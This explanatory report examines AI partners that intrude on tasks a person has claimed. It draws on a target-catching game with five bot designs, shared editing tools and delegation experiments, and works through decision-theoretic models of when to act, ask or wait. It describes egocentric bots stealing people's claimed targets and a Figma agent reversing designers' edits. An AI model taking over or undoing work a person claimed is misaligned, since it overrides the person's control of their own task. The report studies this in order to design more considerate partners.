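# Considerate and egocentric AI collaborators: what happens when an AI partner takes over tasks a person has claimed

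## What it means for an AI partner to intrude on someone's task

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work on the same task, and the actions of both affect the outcome. They have to settle who does what, and designers have built AI partners that handle this differently. A considerate partner takes the person's claims or aims into account when choosing its actions. An egocentric partner chooses the actions that score highest under its own plan and ignores what the person is doing. Researchers have built both kinds and tested them with people to learn which kind people prefer to work with and which makes the better team.

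In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Irvine and the Honda Research Institute, people played a video game beside an AI, catching targets worth various numbers of points as they drifted across a round arena. A player claims a target by clicking on it, which marks it with a cross-hair in that player's colour and sends the player's avatar to catch it. Suppose a person clicks on a ten-point target, and when their avatar is halfway there, the AI's avatar cuts across and catches it first. The team still gets the points, but the person has lost the catch and the seconds they spent chasing it. One player wrote that a bot "felt like it was competing against me". Another liked a bot because "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target".

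The same thing can happen in a shared document when someone types the first line of a paragraph and the AI writes the rest.

### Claims, and how an AI can know of them

A claimed task is a part of the shared work that a person has taken on, either by saying so or by visibly starting it. An AI partner intrudes when it acts on a claimed task without being asked, however well it does the task and whatever its motive. The egocentric bot in the target game, for example, has no data on which target the person has clicked, so it cannot respect a claim. Mayer and colleagues count its intrusions as "steals", in which the bot catches a target that the person marked first. Some steals are presumably accidental, since an avatar also picks up any target in its path.

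When an AI starts on work that nobody has claimed, such as a pile of books no one has touched, it is giving proactive help, meaning help the person did not ask for. People may or may not welcome it, but the AI hasn't taken the job from anyone.

An AI has to detect that a person has claimed a task before it can leave that task alone. Claims are easiest to detect when people state them explicitly. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) mentions comments such as "Sue will do this", which co-writers use to plan and assign work. It also cites earlier research on "writing territory", the parts of a shared text that a writer treats as their own, and on how co-writers can take edits as criticism. Lehmann and colleagues therefore built an editor whose AI agents never change the text directly, but put their results in comments for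 the writers to use as they choose.

A visible mark can also show that someone has claimed a task. The cross-hair in the target game is a clear example because it is either on a target or not. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent in a shared workspace can appear as a named cursor, and the software can flag a conflict when the agent and a person edit the same region at once. But a cursor is a weaker signal than a cross-hair because it doesn't show how much of the surrounding text someone plans to work on.

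Often a person hasn't said or marked which task they have claimed, and the AI has to infer it from what they do. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) uses a simulated office in which a person and a robot unpack deliveries of books and documents. The robot estimates the person's current action from their position and the state of the objects around them, and works out which objects they can see. It brings a label of a certain colour if it is confident that the person needs it, and otherwise asks. People can notice when such an inference is wrong. One participant in the pilot study remarked that it was odd that the robot wanted to bring a blue label when two green documents were lying there.

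Such mistakes can undo a person's work. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten professional designers an AI agent that worked alongside them on a shared canvas in the design program Figma. The agent tracked changes to the canvas without separating the designer's from its own. When a designer edited something while the agent was running, the agent sometimes misread the edit or reversed it. Son and colleagues then built a second version that keeps the two sets of changes separate.

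Even then, knowing who made a change doesn't show what the change means. A designer who recolours one button may want only that button changed, may be showing the agent how to treat all of them, or may be working on a separate copy that the agent should leave alone. Son and colleagues suggest that cursor movements and the part of the canvas on screen could help an agent guess when someone is about to step in. They caution that watching for a long time isn't enough evidence by itself, since people also watch an agent to learn what it can do. Four of the twelve designers who tried the second version wanted more direct controls over the agent's on-screen figure. Such controls would let them move it out of their work area, which would again be an explicit claim.

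### Advising and acting

An AI partner can intrude on someone's task only if it takes actions of its own. Mayer and colleagues begin their paper by distinguishing AI that supports a human decision-maker from AI that acts towards a shared goal. Much of what people call working with AI is the first kind, where the AI only gives advice. That advice may be wrong or badly timed, but the person still decides and keeps the task.

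In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a maze game in which a language model can either advise a person or act itself. The person and the model each have an avatar, and the team succeeds as soon as either avatar reaches the target. Only one avatar moves per turn, and the model decides which. It can move its own avatar or give the move to the person, with or without a recommended direction. The person can override a recommendation, but not a move the model makes with its own avatar, because that move uses up the turn.

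The office game divides the robot's autonomy more finely, into four settings. Suppose the robot is sorting rubbish when the doorbell rings for a new delivery, which either partner could accept. With no autonomy, the robot carries on sorting. At the low setting it asks the person what to do, and at the moderate setting it suggests answering the door and waits for a yes. At the high setting it goes to the door and tells the person about the switch. Only at the high setting could it reach the door ahead of a person who was already walking there. Some of the other work is safe from intrusion at every setting, because only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can pick up labels. If a better plan requires the person to switch tasks, even the high-autonomy robot can only suggest the change.

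This distinction rules out much of the research on human-AI teams. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the experiments in 53 papers by how each team divided its roles, leadership and communication. In the largest group, with 18 studies, one AI assists one person, who makes the final decision. Another group, with only four studies, has one person and one AI in the same role, as when both drive cars in the football video game *Rocket League* and either can go for the ball. Hughes and Habli searched only for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so their count leaves out experiments under other labels, such as "human-AI collaboration". Still, findings about AI advisers seem much more plentiful than findings about AI partners that could get in someone's way.

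### Four outcomes that can come apart

Researchers who study such partners measure several outcomes, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- Preference is which partner a person chooses, or rates higher, after working with it. In the target game each participant played with two bots and then picked one.
- Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the partner to do the right thing. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.
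- Reliance is what people do with a partner: whether they hand over work, accept its output or override it.
- Team performance is the joint result of person and AI, for example the sum of their points.

Trust and reliance are the two concepts people most often confuse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They point out that someone who has little trust in a system may still have to rely on it.

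Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students whose use of AI did not match their trust in it. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it anyway because it was private and always available. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight students' accounts of their own habits can't establish how common this pattern is, but they are enough to show that a questionnaire about trust won't reliably predict what people do.

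Preference also needs to be separated from team performance, since people might simply like whichever partner wins them more points. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) addresses this by holding objective performance constant in its analysis. Participants rate how enjoyable, predictable and effective a partner is, both when they can set its behaviour and when they can't.

Respecting a person's claim to a task can raise or lower the team's score, depending on how good the person's claims are and what else there is to do. Suppose there are two targets in the arena, worth ten and six points, and each player has time to catch one. The person heads for the ten. If the AI goes for the six and both succeed, the team gets sixteen points. If the AI takes the ten instead and the six drifts out of the arena, the team gets ten points, all from the AI, though the total doesn't show who earned them.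 But if the person has misjudged the distance and will miss the ten, the AI brings in six points by respecting the claim and ten by ignoring it.

### Why so many game-playing agents are egocentric

Few developers set out to build an inconsiderate partner. The behaviour follows from how they train agents for games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, describe the traditional method, self-play, in which a single joint policy controls every player. A policy is a rule that turns what a player has seen so far into the next action. Training adjusts the policy π to raise its expected return:

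J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that the players share at each step until the game ends, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards, and E is the average over the ways the game could go. The sum does not record which player earned a reward or whether another player was already on the way to it, so a steal counts against the AI only if it lowers the total.

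A copy of itself is also an unusually easy partner for an agent, because both follow the same conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues explain that the habits an agent learns with such partners often fail with people. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) identifies rigidity as the most notable limitation of agents trained this way.

Later methods widen the range of partners in training. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) covers Other-Play, which uses the known symmetries of a game to discourage arbitrary conventions, and Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of partners at different stages of learning. Both still assume that every partner is trying to maximise the game's reward, which leaves out someone who wants to catch the target they picked even when the AI could catch it sooner. Hidden-utility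 self-play, also covered in the survey, drops this assumption and represents human biases as hidden rewards.

Researchers can program an egocentric partner by hand as well as train one. The one in the target game is a hand-written planning algorithm, so it is easy to change one rule at a time and see what people think of the change.

### Two claims and the evidence for them

Mayer and colleagues conclude that people dislike intrusion whatever the partner's skill, and that considerate partners can match or beat partners designed purely to maximise performance. If these conclusions hold generally, they matter well beyond one game.

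To test whether people dislike intrusive partners, a study needs partners that differ in skill as well as in how considerate they are, because people might forgive a lot in a partner that wins them the game. The study also has to separate intrusion from its usual effects, because an AI that keeps taking a person's targets will tend to outscore them and leave them with less to do, and either of those could be what the person dislikes instead.

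The claim about performance uses the word "can", so a single task where a considerate partner does as well would make it true. It would be more useful to know which tasks those are. "Match" is also ambiguous, because failing to find a difference between two teams is a weaker result than finding that they perform equally.

The evidence comes from several kinds of research. Theoretical work predicts when deferring to a person should help or hurt a team, and explains why people might mind losing a task. In experiments with shared games, researchers can count every steal and every point, though the players are usually newcomers with little at stake. Other researchers train AI partners to serve a person's aims and then test them, measure trust by questionnaire, or have an AI offer unrequested help. Field studies, usage records and surveys cover people doing their actual jobs, where losing a task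 may matter much more, but it is much harder to establish who had claimed which task before the AI started on it.

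## What theory predicts about team results and about people's dislike

A short calculation illustrates when an AI partner helps its team by leaving a claimed task alone, and when doing so loses the team points. The calculation was made for this report and is not a result from any of the studies.

### What it costs to respect a claim

Suppose a person has claimed an item worth v points and will secure it with probability p. The best unclaimed item is worth w points, and the AI is sure to secure any item it tries for. If the AI takes the claimed item, the person can use the freed time to earn h points elsewhere.

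- If the AI respects the claim, the team can expect pv + w.
- If the AI intrudes, the team gets v + h.

Intruding pays only if v + h is more than pv + w, which rearranges to:

v(1 − p) + h > w

The left side is what the team gains from the intrusion, which is the points the person might have missed plus whatever they earn with the freed time. The right side is what the AI gives up by not going elsewhere.

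Suppose the person is chasing a ten-point target and has a 90% chance of catching it. There is also a free target worth six points, and the person could earn two points with the time an intrusion would free up. Respecting the claim gives the team 9 + 6 = 15 points on average, and intruding gives 10 + 2 = 12. If the arena is nearly empty, so that the free target and the person's freed time are worth only one point each, respecting the claim gives 10 points and intruding gives 11. Respecting claims therefore loses the team little or nothing when there is plenty of other work, but more when work is scarce. It also loses more when the person is likely to fail. In the example with the six-point target, intruding becomes the better choice once the person's chance of a catch drops below 60%.

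Timing also changes h. If the AI takes the ten before the person has set off, the person may be able to go and catch the six, and the team ends up with 16 points. If the AI takes it when the person is almost there, the freed time is worth very little. The calculation also assumes that the AI never misses, which favors the AI. If the AI is no better than the person at catching the ten, intruding gains nothing on that target, and the team gains only h.

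An egocentric partner only compares v with w, so it goes for the ten in both situations. This leaves the team three points worse off when the six is available and one point better off when the arena is nearly empty. If those were the only two situations, the team would score more on average with a partner that always respected claims, unless the arena was nearly empty more than three-quarters of the time.

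So a considerate partner can beat one built to score as much as possible, but only because the egocentric partner models its teammate poorly. An AI that knew p and h, and chose whichever action gave the larger team total, would respect the claim in one situation and intrude in the other. No fixed policy of consideration could do better on average. The main reason this conclusion could be wrong is that p and h may change. If people try less hard or stop planning ahead after a few steals, intrusion is worse for the team total than calculated.

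### Acting, waiting or asking

The calculation assumes that the AI knows what the person has claimed, and it counts only points. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a more general rule for a system that is unsure what the user wants and whose mistakes can annoy the user as well as waste time. Its example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates from the text how likely the user is to want to schedule something. It can then do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment without asking.

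Call the estimated probability q. Write A for acting, G for the case where the user wants the service, and ¬ for "not". Each of the four combinations has a utility u between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are:

Acting: q·u(A,G) + (1 − q)·u(A,¬G)

Not acting: q·u(¬A,G) + (1 − q)·u(¬A,¬G)

The system should act when the top line is larger. Setting the two lines equal gives the threshold probability q*:

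q* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here the harm is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is how much worse it is to act than to hold back when the user doesn't want the service. The benefit is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is how much better it is to act than to hold back when the user does want it.

In an invented example, acting is worth 1 if the user wants the system to act and 0.4 if not, while holding back is worth 0.4 if the user wants it to act and 0.8 if not. Compared with holding back, acting gains 0.6 when it is wanted and loses 0.4 when it is unwanted, so the system should act when it is more than 40% sure that the user wants it to.

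A dislike of intrusion would lower u(A,¬G), the utility of unwanted action. If it lowered that utility from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold would rise to 50%. In Horvitz's example, the more deeply a user is concentrating on another task, the worse an unwanted action is, so the system should be surer before it acts. When a user is in a hurry, the threshold falls because failing to provide needed help is worse.

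Asking adds a third line to the comparison. It usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than a wanted one. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user wants the service and 0.7 when they don't. With the original utilities, the system should wait if q is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 60%, and act above that. If the utility of unwanted action drops to 0.2, the upper threshold rises to about 71% and the lower one doesn't change. Accounting for people's dislike of unwanted action therefore makes the system ask in some cases where it would have acted, while it still waits in the same cases as before.

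The prediction depends on how the designer defines G. In the target game, a person who clicks on a target obviously wants someone on the team to catch it, and if G is that goal, the AI would be nearly certain that it should act. But the person may want to make the catch themselves. If G means "the person wants the AI to do this", the click is strong evidence against G, and even a perfect catch by the AI counts as an unwanted action.

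Help that someone wants can still come too early. In a user study, Horvitz found that LookOut's users spent more time on longer messages before calling up the scheduling service, so LookOut delays its offers according to message length. The paper describes design principles and a working system. It reports no other user study and has no test of whether people liked the result.

### Good advice that leaves people worse off

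An AI can also lower a person's results without doing any of their task, by giving advice that would be right for a more obedient user. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a problem that has at most two moves. At the start, going left earns 0.5 points and ends the task. Going right leads to another choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1.

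The best plan is to go right twice. An inexperienced user goes left and takes the 0.5, and would choose at random if they ever got to the other choice. Now an assistant suggests going right each time, and the user accepts each suggestion with probability a. There is a 1 − a chance that they ignore the first suggestion and earn 0.5. Otherwise they reach the risky choice, where following the advice some of the time and guessing the rest earns them a points on average. Their expected result is therefore:

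(1 − a)/2 + a²

This is more than 0.5 only if a is above one half. A user who accepts 80% of suggestions gets 0.74 on average, well above what they would get alone. A user who accepts a quarter of them gets about 0.44, which is worse than having no assistant, because the advice draws them away from the safe option to a situation where mistakes do more harm, and then they don't follow most of it.

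Dieckow and Murena's solution is for the assistant to plan around how often the user accepts suggestions and what the user does after rejecting one. They prove that if the assistant knows both, its help never leaves the user with a lower expected return than they would get alone. In tests with simulated users navigating a grid, this planning helped most when the user rarely accepted advice, and did worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept it. In a version where users became less willing to accept suggestions over time and the assistant could stay silent, it learned to save its suggestions for the moments that mattered most.

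No people took part in these tests, and a user can turn down a suggestion, unlike an intrusion. But shared work could easily have the same structure. An AI that takes over the first half of a job and does it the best way it knows might leave the person with a second half they can't manage.

### Unequal scores

None of this explains why a person would mind an intrusion that helps the team. The simplest explanation is that people want points for themselves, and a steal takes some away. They may also care how their score compares with their partner's.

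The standard model of this in economics comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They call it inequity aversion, and assume that some people will give up money to make an outcome more equal. If a person earns x and their partner earns y, the person's utility is:

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

The number α sets how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1, and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They base this partly on experiments in which people ranked possible payments to themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, though less strongly.

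Under this formula, a person can prefer a partner with whom both the team and the person score lower. Suppose α is 0.5. With a considerate partner, the person and the AI score 50 points each, so the team gets 100 and the person's utility is 50. With an egocentric partner, the person scores 55 and the AI scores 75, so the team gets 130. But the person is 20 points behind the AI, which takes 10 off their utility and leaves them with 45, so they would choose the considerate partner. Someone with an α below 0.25 would choose the egocentric one.

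Some people seem to have a much higher α. Fehr and Schmidt argue from bargaining and public-goods experiments that at least a few people have an α around 4, which means they would pay a dollar to cut the other player's earnings by $1.25.

The model may not carry over to AI partners. In those experiments the other player was a person who took the money home, whereas nobody gets the points that a bot scores. Fehr and Schmidt say that whom people compare themselves with is an empirical question, and that social closeness probably affects it. People might not compare themselves with a bot at all, or they might treat its score as a measure of how well they themselves played. The second reaction is closer to self-threat, the feeling that something casts doubt on one's own competence, which *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) links to unrequested help.

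The formula also leaves out how the scores came about. If the AI finishes 20 points ahead, the person's utility is the same whether the AI stole those points or found them in an empty corner of the arena. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter, and contrast their model with Matthew Rabin's earlier one, in which people judge whether an action was kind or hostile. They left intentions out to keep the mathematics manageable for games with many players, though they think their formula can capture some of the effect indirectly.

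### The value of doing it oneself

People may also object to a steal because they wanted to do the task themselves. Economists have tried to measure this wish by putting a price on it. But people have good practical reasons to keep control, such as thinking they'll do a better job, so an experiment has to separate these from the value of control itself.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) did this with a quiz in *The Control Premium*. According to their 2012 working paper, each participant looked briefly at questions from their own quiz and from a partner's, and estimated their own and their partner's chances of answering correctly. They then chose repeatedly between two bets. One paid $20 if they got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if their partner got a different question right. Someone who only wanted money would pick the bet they had rated more likely to pay.

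Given their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to have the payment depend on their own answer. Unequal pay can't explain this, because the choice of bet didn't affect what the partner earned.

Individuals varied a lot around these averages. In the working paper, 69 participants made choices that fitted a consistent price for control. By the stricter of two estimates, 18 would pay to keep control, six would pay to give it up, and 45 showed no clear preference. Participants gave up expected earnings mostly when the two bets were about equally likely to pay. When the estimated chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, they almost always took the better bet.

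This is evidence against the strong form of the claim that people dislike intrusion whatever the partner's skill. If control is worth around 10% of earnings to people, then a partner that raises their earnings by much more than that should win most of them over, even if it takes their tasks. But the quiz may understate how people feel about a claimed task. Participants answered all their own questions whichever bet they chose and only decided whose answer they would be paid for, so nobody took any work away from them. Someone who has already spent several seconds chasing a target would also lose that effort if the partner took it.

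*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports a second set of experiments, which concern the right to make a decision rather than having one's pay depend on one's own performance. A decision right has instrumental value if it lets people get an outcome they prefer. Bartling and colleagues developed a method to measure any value that remains after subtracting this instrumental value, and found that the large majority of their subjects valued the right itself.

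*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) compares three possible motives for valuing control for its own sake: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. In its experiments in France and Japan, participants in both countries valued control in this way, but self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. If that holds for work with an AI, people would mind a bot taking over their task because they wanted to do it themselves, and it shouldn't matter much that the bot has no authority over anyone.

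Experiments with AI agents fit this explanation fairly well. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had the same participants decide whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants delegated too few decisions to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI, which suggests that distrust of AI isn't the main obstacle to delegation. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf think people may simply prefer to make their own decisions.

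People's wish for control can also reduce a group's earnings. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "Advisor" recommended trades, a "Coach" commented on trades the player had drafted, and a "Delegate" traded on the player's behalf. The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of participants and the Delegate of 19%, but only the Delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The model's proposals were better for the group than the players' own in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or ignored them.

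Here the group did worse under the arrangement that left people in charge, which is the opposite of what one would hope for from considerate partners. But the result fits the cost rule, because the model was much better at the task than the players and had no other work to do when they turned it down. Players chose each turn whether to use the Delegate, so it never intruded on anyone, and the experiment can't show how people would react to an AI that traded without permission.

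### Telling the explanations apart

An ordinary game can't separate these explanations, because a partner that steals a lot affects the person's score, the gap between the players and the person's control all at once. An experimenter has to change one of these while holding the others constant. The table shows which partner a person would be expected to prefer if only one motive mattered.

| Difference between the two partners | Wants own points | Dislikes being behind | Wants control |
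|---|---|---|---|
| One steals and the other doesn't, but both games end with the same two scores | No preference | No preference | The one that doesn't steal |
| Neither steals and the person's score is the same, but one AI finishes further ahead | No preference | The one with the smaller lead | No preference |
| Both take the same claimed targets, but one asks first and the person agrees | No preference | No preference | The one that asks |

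The clearest evidence that people dislike intrusion itself would be the pattern in the top row, where people avoid the partner that steals even though neither player's score has changed. Mayer and colleagues recorded both steals and score inequality in the target game, so they could at least compare the two statistically.

Even that pattern could have other explanations. People may see a steal as hostile, as in Rabin's theory. If so, they should forgive accidental steals more readily than deliberate ones, even though they lose the same target either way.

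Or they may be overconfident. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of catching the ten-point target but believes it is 90%, with the six-point target still free and h equal to 2. The AI's steal gains the team a point on average, but the person thinks it loses the team three. This person objects to what looks like a bad decision, not to the intrusion itself. Showing them how often they miss such targets should change their mind, whereas someone who wants control would still object.

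Both the inequity model and the control premium imply that people weigh their dislike of a partner against what they earn with it, so they should accept a partner that earns them enough, however often it steals their tasks. To show that people dislike intrusion regardless of the partner's skill, an experiment would have to keep raising people's gain from the intrusive partner, well past the 8% to 15% in the quiz, and find that most still reject it.

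## The target-catching experiment: the game and its five AI partners

Mayer and colleagues tested five AI partners in their target game. One chases targets regardless of what the person is doing, and the other four are modified versions of it that leave the person's target alone. The team posted the study in February 2025 and revised it that October. The version published in February 2026 adds a smaller second experiment.

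The AI has its own avatar in this game, which is based on an earlier one where the AI only gave advice. In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) had people play the earlier game, catching moving targets while an assistant suggested the best moves. They found that the suggestions neither helped nor harmed learning.

### The arena and its targets

The game runs in a web browser. Each player moves a coloured square around a circular arena. The targets are circles that enter at the edge, cross in a straight line at constant speed and disappear when they reach the edge again. An orange fill shows how many points each target is worth, between 0 and 15.

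Low-value targets are more common than high-value ones. The game draws the values from a Beta(1, 2) distribution, in which probability falls linearly from the lowest value to the highest, and sorts them into whole points. The average target is worth about five points, and only about one in ten is worth more than ten.

To chase a target, a player clicks on it once and the game steers the avatar to the best meeting point. Mayer and colleagues calculate this point with a quadratic equation. Suppose the target is at position p relative to the avatar and has velocity v, and the avatar's speed is s. They meet after a time t if the avatar can cover the distance to the target's new position in that time:

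|p + vt| = st

Squaring both sides gives:

(s² − |v|²)t² − 2(p·v)t − |p|² = 0

Every target is between 1% and 50% slower than the avatar, so this equation always has exactly one positive solution. A player could catch any target in an endless arena, but in the real one the meeting point may lie outside the edge. If a target is 100 pixels away and moving straight away from the avatar at half the avatar's speed, the avatar travels 200 pixels to catch it. If the target moves at 90% of the avatar's speed, the chase takes 1,000 pixels, and the target may well have left the arena by then.

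If a player clicks on a target the avatar can't catch, the game gives no warning and sends the avatar to the edge, where it stays until the player clicks on something else. Players can change targets at any time, or click on a shaded point in the middle to send the avatar back there. An avatar also catches any target it runs into on the way.

Each player's cross-hair consists of four triangles. The game rotates the AI's by 45 degrees so that both cross-hairs remain visible when they are on the same target. A person can therefore see that the AI is after their target before they lose it. A panel beside the arena shows the person's score, the AI's score and the team's score. The stated goal is to get the highest possible team score.

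The arena holds at most five targets in one condition and at most 15 in the other. With five, the players are much more likely to want the same one. Mayer and colleagues also designed the game so that catching targets quickly doesn't bring new ones sooner. A caught target vanishes, but its replacement arrives only when the caught target would have reached the edge. Two fast players can therefore leave the arena nearly empty.

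### The planner that all five share

All five partners use the same hand-written planning algorithm. The game had to run on participants' own computers, and running partners trained by reinforcement learning there in real time would have been computationally difficult. The planner works as follows:

1. It lists every sequence of one, two or three targets that the AI could try to catch.
2. For each sequence, it works out where the avatar and the remaining targets will be after each catch.
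3. It adds up the points in each sequence, giving less weight to later catches.
4. It picks the sequence with the highest total and sends the avatar towards the first target in it.
5. It keeps recalculating as targets appear and disappear, but changes plan only if the new one is at least 20% better.

Limiting sequences to three catches keeps the calculation fast enough for live play. With five targets there are 5 + 20 + 60 = 85 sequences to check. With 15 there are 2,955, and allowing a fourth catch would add another 32,760.

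Later catches count for less because something better may turn up in the meantime. The planner estimates K, the number of new targets that will have arrived by the time the AI sets off for a later catch, and multiplies the value of that catch by 0.9 to the power K. If the first catch counts in full, a sequence of targets worth v₁, v₂ and v₃ has the value:

V = v₁ + 0.9^K₂ · v₂ + 0.9^K₃ · v₃

For example, suppose the targets are worth 10, 8 and 6 points, and the planner estimates one new arrival before the second catch and three before the third. The sequence is then worth 10 + 7.2 + 4.4, or about 21.6 points. Mayer and colleagues chose 0.9 because it scored well in simulations with different numbers of targets.

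The AI switches plans only if the new one is worth at least 20% more, so it would leave a 20-point plan only for one worth at least 24. The researchers chose this threshold because people in pilot studies found the AI erratic when the threshold was lower, and it seemed too rigid when the threshold was higher. Even the egocentric partner is therefore designed partly to suit the people playing with it, and it might score more without this rule.

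The planner also adds up only the AI's own catches. Mayer and colleagues call the unmodified version "performance-maximizing", but it optimizes for the AI's score rather than the team's.

### How the partners differ

**Ignorant** is the unmodified planner, which gets no data on the person's clicks. It recalculates when the person catches a target, but only because that target is gone.

**Omit** uses the person's click to remove the clicked target from the planner's list, along with any others the person will run into on the way to it. If the person clicks on something else, Omit updates the list, and the abandoned targets become available again.

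**Divide** follows the same rule as Omit and also keeps to its own half of the arena. The boundary between the halves runs through the centre, at right angles to the line from the centre to the person's avatar. Divide considers only targets it can catch in the half without the person. The boundary turns as the person moves, and when they are near the centre, a small step can turn it a long way. If the person clicks on a target in the AI's half, Divide leaves that target alone too.

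**Delay** also follows Omit's rule, but pauses after a catch before choosing its next target. The pause approximates the person's reaction time, the time between finishing one action and starting the next. It is based on a moving average of the last five reaction times, so the AI slows down or speeds up with the person. Mayer and colleagues added the pause so the AI would not outscore people simply by reacting faster.

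**Bottom-Feeder** again follows Omit's rule but reverses the point values, so it goes for the least valuable targets available. This leaves the valuable ones to the person, even though the strategy looks irrational.

Ignorant and Omit differ only in whether the AI takes account of the person's claim, so comparing them is the best way to judge the effect of consideration. The other three partners each add one more change. Mayer and colleagues did not test every combination, so no partner pauses like Delay but still chases the person's target. With only one intrusive partner, the experiment can't show how people would react to intrusive partners with different levels of skill.

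### One moment in the game with each partner

An invented example shows how these rules lead to different choices. The arena holds five targets worth 32 points in all. The person is on the left and has just clicked on target A. The AI is on the right and has just made a catch, so it needs a new plan.

| Target | Points | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | The person has clicked on it, but the AI could get there first |
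| B | 3 | It lies on the person's way to A |
| C | 9 | The AI would catch it in the left half |
| D | 6 | The AI would catch it in the right half |
| E | 2 | The AI would catch it in the right half |

If the AI has time for two catches, in either order, and the planner estimates one new arrival before the second catch, the second catch counts for 90% of its value.

Ignorant can choose from all five targets. Its best plan is to catch A and then C, worth 12 + 8.1 = 20.1. The person picks up B on the way to A and then loses A.

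Omit can't choose A or B. Its best plan is C and then D, worth 9 + 5.4 = 14.4, and the person catches both A and B.

Delay has the same plan as Omit but pauses before setting off for C and again before choosing its next target. If the second pause is long enough, D gets away.

Divide can't choose C either, because it would have to catch it in the person's half. That leaves D and then E.

Like Omit, Bottom-Feeder can choose from C, D and E. If it reverses the values by subtracting each from 15, E counts as 13 points, D as 9 and C as 6. It goes for E and then D.

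| Partner | AI catches | AI's points | Person's points | Team's points | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | A, C | 21 | 3 | 24 | 8 |
| Omit | C, D | 15 | 15 | 30 | 2 |
| Delay | C | 9 | 15 | 24 | 8 |
| Divide | D, E | 8 | 15 | 23 | 9 |
| Bottom-Feeder | E, D | 8 | 15 | 23 | 9 |

These totals would change if the person had time for another catch. After losing A to Ignorant, they might still reach D, which would bring the team to 30 points, the same as with Omit. With Divide or Bottom-Feeder, they might also catch C, which would give the team all 32 points.

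Divide and Bottom-Feeder take the same targets here only because the two lowest-value ones are on the right. If C and E swapped places, Divide would take C and D, while Bottom-Feeder would still take E and D.

If a person playing with Omit changes their mind and clicks on C instead of A, Omit takes C off its list and puts A back on, so it turns towards A. Clicking can keep the AI off only one target at a time, plus any on the way to it. Someone who plans to catch A and then C can't mark C in advance. If Omit takes C, it hasn't intruded on a claimed task in the sense used here, though the person may well feel that it has.

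Even Omit can steal by accident, if its avatar runs into the person's target on the way to another. Mayer and colleagues count steals by the person as well as by the AI. Read literally, their definition of a steal might also cover a target that the person marked and then gave up, like A in the last example. Anyone rebuilding the game would have to decide whether to count those.

### The participants and what they did

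Mayer and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded 13 for incomplete responses and analysed the other 287. Participants were aged 18 to 84, with an average age of 35, and 53% identified as female.

Before playing, each participant completed an interactive tutorial and had to show that they understood the game. They then played with two of the five partners. Five partners make ten possible pairs, so about 29 people played with each pair if the researchers assigned them evenly.

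The experiment had two blocks, one with up to five targets at a time and one with up to 15. In each block the participant played one three-minute round with each partner, for 12 minutes of play in all. The researchers balanced the order of the partners and blocks across participants so that neither practice nor tiredness would favour one condition.

The researchers also disguised the partners so that people would judge each bot on the round they had just played, not on what they remembered from the first block. A participant met a green bot and a purple bot in the first block, then the same pair in new colours, copper and blue, in the second. The bots introduced themselves by colour, with messages such as "Howdy! I'm Green-Bot." The number of targets also changed between blocks, so the bots were hard to recognise.

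After each block, participants rated both bots side by side on eight statements, using a seven-point scale. The statements covered whether:

- the person and the bot were a team
- the bot was competent
- the person understood the bot's intentions
- the bot understood the person's intentions
- the person contributed more to the team's performance
- the bot was easy to play with
- the bot was fun to play with
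- the two had a similar playing style

Participants then had to choose which of the two bots they preferred to play with, with no ties allowed, and explain why in a few words. None of the eight statements was about trust, so the experiment provides some evidence about preference and team performance but very little about whether people would depend on these partners.

Everyone received $5 for about 25 minutes, regardless of their score. People lost no money by choosing a worse-scoring partner, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid intrusion.

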